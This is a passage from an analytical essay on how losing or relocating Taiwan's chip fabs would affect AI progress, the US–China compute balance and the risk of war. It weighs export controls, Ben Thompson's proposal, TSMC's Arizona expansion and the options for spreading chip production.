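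If a war destroyed the fabs, the loss would last much longer. The forum essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world processor production would drop to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months seems too short to replace TSMC's chip volume, since a single fab usually takes longer than that to build, and 15 years seems too long for AI chips, because AI companies would pay very high prices for the first new capacity. RAND's estimate of two to five years is more plausible, though recovery would probably take closer to five, because every company building a fab would be ordering EUV machines from ASML at the same time.

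In the illustration, a three-year halt with the same yearly additions would leave the United States with 160 units and China with 50, a lead of about 3 to 1. The American chips would also be getting old. IFP finds that companies have trained leading models on each recent generation of chips for about four years, although they would presumably use old chips for longer if they couldn't buy better ones.

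China's capture of Taiwan's fabs would be the worst outcome for the United States if China could keep them running. CNAS (2022) calculated that control of Taiwan's chip facilities and workforce would give China about half of the world's chip production capacity and almost all of the most advanced capacity. But most analysts doubt that China could secure the workforce by force. Much of TSMC's advantage is in its engineers' skills, some of which only a few people have, and the engineers could flee or refuse to cooperate.

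The fabs would probably also lose the ASML engineers who service the lithography machines. Martin and colleagues mention that equipment makers might be able to disable their machines remotely. Chinese engineers already make 7 nm chips without EUV machines, so they might restart some of the older lines, but running the 3 nm lines that make the best AI chips would be far harder.

These doubts are convincing for a war but less so for a negotiated takeover. In RAND's peaceful scenario, the fabs kept running, most of the staff stayed at first, and the American industry team wanted to keep buying chips. ASML might also want to keep selling to its largest customers. China's ability to run the fabs would then depend on whether the United States and its allies were willing to cut off their own chip supply to stop it.

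### Would a halt make AI safer?

Losing Taiwan's fabs would almost certainly slow AI progress, but it would not stop it, because better algorithms would keep getting more out of the chips companies already had. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training. But Heim points out that efficiency improvements often come from large experiments, which also need chips.

Some people who worry about AI would see a benefit in a delay of several years. If AI is advancing faster than anyone can learn to make it safe, the delay would give safety researchers time to catch up. Companies would find it hard to train much larger models, whatever their competitors did.

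Others would worry more about the narrower American lead, because a large lead makes it easier to be cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage in compute and estimates that the proposed safety rules would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If the lead were only 4 to 1, the United States might be unwilling to give up even that much.

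There is little basis for this fear, because a rule that reduced US compute by 2 percent would only shrink a lead of 4 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1. But leaders might not do this calculation, and might drop the rules anyway when they saw China's fabs running while their own supply had stopped.

The forum essay's author takes both possibilities seriously and is unsure which country would come out ahead, because China also depends on Taiwan and the United States would stop selling it chips. The last row of the illustration differs from the one above it for the same reason. The author worries more that leaders might realise the importance of advanced AI in the middle of a war, then start secret government projects and attack each other's fabs and data centres, leaving little room for safety research or agreements. The author adds that enough sabotage could delay advanced AI considerably, but describes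 most of this as speculation that someone should model properly.

The effect on AI development and safety would depend largely on how the fabs stopped. Their destruction would cause the longest delay, but the delay would come during a war between the United States and China, the two countries that most need to agree on AI safety. A blockade of a few months would have a small effect on chip supply, but it might harm safety more than that suggests, because both governments would end up more afraid of each other and AI development would soon return to full speed.

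## Whether export controls and fabs abroad reduce the danger

The US government uses its leverage over the chip supply chain to restrict what China can buy, and it presses TSMC to build fabs outside Taiwan, which should reduce fragility. Both policies may also change how likely China is to attack Taiwan, if the silicon shield theory is at all true.

According to the "silicon shield" theory, Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack in two ways. China needs the chips, so it would hurt itself by starting a war that stopped the fabs. The United States needs them too, so it has a strong reason to defend the island. Patel and colleagues write that Taiwan's government is proud of the shield but plays down the term to avoid raising tensions with China.

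Other people fear that China might invade Taiwan to seize its fabs. In the CSET policy brief *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hunt (2022) thought China was unlikely to invade for this reason, since it could not run damaged fabs without allied tools and materials. He still thought the chance of an invasion was rising, because China has long wanted Taiwan for other reasons.

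### How export controls could weaken the shield

A newer criticism is that China might attack to stop the fabs rather than to own them. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Sam Bresnick of CSET made this case in August 2025. The argument of Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, has five steps:

1. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and the fear of losing them has helped to discourage China from attacking.
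2. US export controls keep the best of these chips from China, so China would now lose less if the fabs stopped.
3. The American lead in AI depends largely on the same chips, so the United States would lose more.
4. Chinese leaders may come to believe that the United States is about to gain an advantage in AI that they could never overcome.
5. An attack on Taiwan would then serve two purposes, unification and slowing down American AI.

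Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics will matter most in Beijing's decision about Taiwan. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, and it would want Taiwan even if the island made no chips. They also list reasons for Xi Jinping to hold back, including a weak economy and an army with corruption scandals and little combat experience.

The fourth step is the most speculative. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi expects AI to match human abilities soon, and they note that China seems more interested in practical uses such as robotics. American progress could change his mind. In June 2026, in testimony that people in Beijing can read, a witness told the US Senate that Anthropic's Mythos model was a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyberattacks.

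The second step is weaker than it looks, because China still gets many chips from Taiwan's fabs. The foundry rules that followed the Huawei case still let TSMC make simpler chips for Chinese designers, including most phone processors. Smugglers also bring in AI chips that the controls forbid. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an estimate that they had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but TSMC must have made most of those chips. Poor enforcement has therefore kept some of the shield in place.

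### Thompson's remedy

Ben Thompson, a business analyst who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reached a similar conclusion in 2020, when the US government barred Huawei from TSMC. He warned that cutting China off would make TSMC less of a deterrent. In February 2025, Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* proposed a response.

Thompson would let Chinese companies, even Huawei, buy Nvidia's best chips and have their own designs made at TSMC. He would also close the loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools, so that Chinese fabs fell further behind. China would then depend on Taiwan again and have a lot to lose from a war. Khan also prioritized controls on tools over controls on chips, but he wanted narrow limits on chip sales as well.

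Thompson argues that China has had good reason to wait, because its military and industrial position has improved every year. But if the United States were about to build AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, using chips from Taiwan that China could not buy, China would do better to act early. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026, adds that China would not need to invade, since missiles could destroy the fabs.

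Thompson admits that his plan would free Chinese AI developers from their main constraint, and he calls parts of it distasteful or even dangerous on their own. He accepts China's renewed dependence as necessary to gain time while the United States builds its own chip industry.

Export controls on chipmaking tools make China need Taiwan's fabs, which should strengthen the "silicon shield", the protection Taiwan gets from that need. But if controls on chips also stop China from buying what the fabs make, China's need for the chips gives it no reason to keep the fabs running. The shield is weakest when the United States applies both kinds of control, as it has since October 2022.

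### The case for keeping the controls

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that the controls were working. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected the gap to reach as much as 17 times by 2027. He also cited IFP's estimates that Huawei's 2026 production would equal the computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, while the United States would get the equivalent of 6.89 million.

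Feith rejects the idea that export controls push China into making its own chips. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, and it was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022. In his view, looser controls would only help it succeed. He does not discuss whether the controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely.

CNAS makes the simpler objection that TSMC can't make enough chips for everyone, so any AI chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. That includes older models, because they compete with new ones for the same wafers, memory and packaging. In March 2026, for example, when uncertainty about the rules held up sales of its H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved some of the TSMC capacity reserved for H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered.

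Thompson's remedy would reduce the American lead even if it prevented a war. By IFP's estimates, each year of selling China about a quarter of Nvidia's output would shrink the American advantage in new computing power almost as much as a year without Taiwan's fabs would. But this comparison leaves out everything else a war would destroy, and Thompson's plan is meant to prevent that war.

CNAS also doubts that sales would make China dependent for long, since Beijing is spending billions on its own chips anyway. The Trump administration partly tested this in December 2025 when it approved H200 sales to China, which Thompson welcomed, but according to Feith no H200s had arrived by April 2026. He suggests that Beijing may have wanted its AI companies to use Huawei's chips, or that the companies may have been waiting for Nvidia's better Blackwell chips or may already have been getting those through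 smugglers and foreign data centres.

The success of Thompson's plan may depend on which explanation is right. If Beijing blocked the purchases, the plan would probably fail, because the United States can't make China accept dependence. If Chinese companies were waiting for something better, his more generous offer might succeed. Records of what the companies ordered and what officials told them would help show which happened. It would also help to know whether Chinese fabs buy fewer tools when their customers can import chips. If the fabs keep expanding at the same speed, Feith and CNAS are right that chip sales don't slow China down.

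The effect on the risk of war is much harder to observe. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument would gain support if Chinese leaders or military writers named American AI as a reason to act against Taiwan. A rise in military pressure after each new export control would be weaker evidence, because Beijing also reacts to Taiwanese elections and American arms sales.

On the current evidence, the controls have a large effect on computing power and probably a small one on the chance of war. But a war over Taiwan would be so destructive that even a small increase in its likelihood could outweigh the controls' benefits, and Feith and CNAS have not ruled out such an increase.

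### Paying for fabs outside Taiwan

Taiwan's chip production can also stop without a war. An earthquake in September 1999 shut the science park in Hsinchu, the centre of the industry, for six days, and memory prices tripled. In 2021 the government took emergency measures to find water for TSMC during a drought. Fabs abroad would protect against such events as well as against China.

In January 2022, after Congress had authorised subsidies under the CHIPS Act but before it had provided the money, Hunt proposed spending at least $23 billion of an assumed $37 billion for general use on four fabs for the most advanced logic chips. He estimated that the fabs would meet all American demand for these chips through 2027. A 2 nm fab would need about $32 billion of investment, of which the government would provide $6 billion.

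Hunt proposed dividing the money among three companies, with two fabs for TSMC and one each for Intel and Samsung. Designers tailor chips to one foundry's process, so a new Intel fab would be little help to TSMC's customers in a shortage. He based the split on his estimate that TSMC made 55 percent of the advanced logic chips Americans used, Intel 25 percent and Samsung 20 percent.

His estimates of demand are badly out of date. He calculated the companies' shares from sales of phones, tablets, computers, consoles and servers, and assumed that demand for advanced chips would grow 5 percent a year. CNAS reports that production of AI computing power is now more than tripling every year. But his point about dividing the money has held up, because Nvidia's customers still can't get around a shortage at TSMC by going to Intel.

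Fabs alone would not have been enough. In a June 2022 report for CSET, John VerWey warned that the United States also had little packaging capacity, and that the CHIPS Act allowed the government to fund advanced packaging but did not require it to. He wanted the government to favour companies that would build packaging plants beside their fabs, which was good advice, especially for AI chips.

### Arizona at the end of 2026

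TSMC's planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in May 2020 to more than $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. James's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026) reports that the company added $100 billion in July 2026 for at least four more plants and for packaging, bringing the total to $265 billion. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at a ceremony in Phoenix on December 4, but Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026) reports that TSMC confirmed it was still $265 billion.

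TSMC has promised most of this money but has not yet spent it. The table combines dates from Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, and two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* and *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*.

| Arizona fab | State of the work |
|---|---|
| First | Making 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024 |
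| Second | Equipment due from the last quarter of 2026, 3 nm production from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
| Fifth | TSMC broke ground on December 4, 2026 |

By the time the second fab makes 3 nm chips, TSMC will have moved on to 2 nm in Taiwan. The first fab's output includes dies for Nvidia's AI chips, but in January 2026 Thompson noted that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TSMC plans two packaging plants at the site. Until they or another American plant can do this work, a blockade of Taiwan would leave Arizona with AI chip dies that no nearby plant could finish.

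The Arizona fab also needs supplies from Asia. Patel and colleagues found in December 2025 that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not set up plants in Arizona. Local suppliers can also disrupt production. After a breakdown at a plant run by Linde, which supplies the fab's gases, impure gas entered the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

The Trump administration wants American fabs to meet 40 percent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Three TSMC fabs should be running by then if the third goes from first equipment to production as quickly as the company expects the second to. Taiwan's government has said it would be impossible to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States, but that is a different and probably much harder target, because Taiwan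 also makes chips for the rest of the world. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government is to provide another $250 billion in credit.

Washington is also trying to coordinate its allies through Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain that 14 countries had signed by April 2026. They include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan, which has only endorsed its principles in a joint statement with the United States. CNAS hopes the group will keep governments from all subsidising the same things and neglecting less visible inputs. A shortage of those inputs could stop fabs anywhere. Chinese companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, and the war in Iran halted production in Qatar, the source of about a third of the world's helium.

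### A closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that the new fabs could make the next few years more dangerous. If China wants to slow American AI by stopping Taiwan's fabs, it has to do so while the United States still depends on them. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Other dates in this period also worry them. Xi has told the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Chinese Communist Party holds a congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

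The logic is sound, but it is a poor argument against building fabs abroad. Without them the window would not close, and China would have the same incentive in 2035 as in 2027. To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, if the yearly chance of an attack meant to stop Taiwan's fabs were 0.5 percent with no fabs abroad, the ten-year risk would be about 4.9 percent. If new fabs abroad doubled the yearly chance to 1 percent for four years and then cut it to 0.1 percent, the ten-year risk would be about 4.5 percent. An attack in the later years would also do less damage, because more of the supply would survive it. A large enough initial increase would raise the ten-year risk, so building the fabs quickly would help.

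Fabs abroad could also weaken the American half of the silicon shield. If the United States could get its AI chips from Arizona, it would have one less reason to fight for Taiwan. Many Taiwanese worry about this, and the Stimson Center says Washington's forceful approach has reduced their trust in the United States. The center still expects closer business ties to strengthen the shield, partly because Taiwan will go on making most of America's advanced chips for years. A more lasting reassurance is that American support for Taiwan does not rest on chips alone. US law has provided for selling the island defensive weapons since 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded.

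### Three ways to spread production

So far, most of the new advanced capacity outside Taiwan belongs to TSMC. Production could also spread to TSMC's competitors in allied countries, or to China, with very different results.

| New advanced fabs | Effect on leverage | Effect on fragility |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's, in allied countries | Almost none | Falls, once packaging and supplies are also available outside Taiwan |
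| Rival foundries', in allied countries | Slightly weaker | Falls most, if customers design chips for more than one foundry |
| Chinese companies', in China | Much weaker | Falls for China but hardly for anyone else |

TSMC's fabs abroad preserve leverage because governments would still deal with the same company, but the location of those fabs matters. Patel and colleagues describe reports that in 2025 TSMC and the White House discussed a fab in the United Arab Emirates. The talks reportedly failed because Washington wanted sovereign control over the site and feared that technology would leak to China. TSMC's chief executive said the company had no plans to build there.

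These fabs reduce fragility less than one might expect from their number. TSMC's headquarters, its main research centre and 87 percent of its employees are in Taiwan. If the island were lost, the Arizona fabs might keep making chips with their existing processes, but TSMC would struggle to develop new ones. Not all of its foreign fabs are useful for AI, either. In late 2025 its Japanese fab was making 28 and 16 nm chips for products such as cars and cameras, and TSMC was building a similar fab in Germany.

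Rival foundries, mainly Samsung and Intel, could survive the loss of TSMC. Hunt judged the danger to South Korea's fabs from North Korea to be low. But the rivals have difficulty finding customers. Thompson explains that it takes years to get a chip working on a new process, and no designer wants to risk this when TSMC is more reliable. He doubts that companies will pay to insure against a war that may never come. He thinks the chip shortage is more likely to persuade them to use a rival, because they are already losing revenue to it and TSMC would invest more if it feared losing their orders.

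Governments would lose a little leverage if production were split among three rival foundries, because a buyer like Sophgo, the Chinese firm whose TSMC dies ended up with Huawei, could try a second foundry after the first refused it. But checking the customers of three companies is not much harder than checking those of one, particularly if the foundries tell each other whom they have turned away. All three would also be subject to American export rules. Rival foundries therefore look like the best kind of dispersal, although they are the hardest to bring about.

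Advanced fabs in China would weaken leverage the most. China could ignore export controls on chips, and inspectors could count the output only if Beijing let them in. If Taiwan's fabs then stopped, the world would still have AI chips, but China would decide who got them. China might worry less about falling behind in AI, but it would also have less to lose from a war.

Feith and Thompson disagree about selling chips to China, but both want to keep it from building such fabs. Feith says chipmaking tools may be the most important export control issue, and that Japanese and Dutch companies still sell China much of what it needs. He supports the MATCH Act, which would press Japan and the Netherlands to adopt the American restrictions. If they refused, the bill would extend US rules to foreign tools that rely on American technology.
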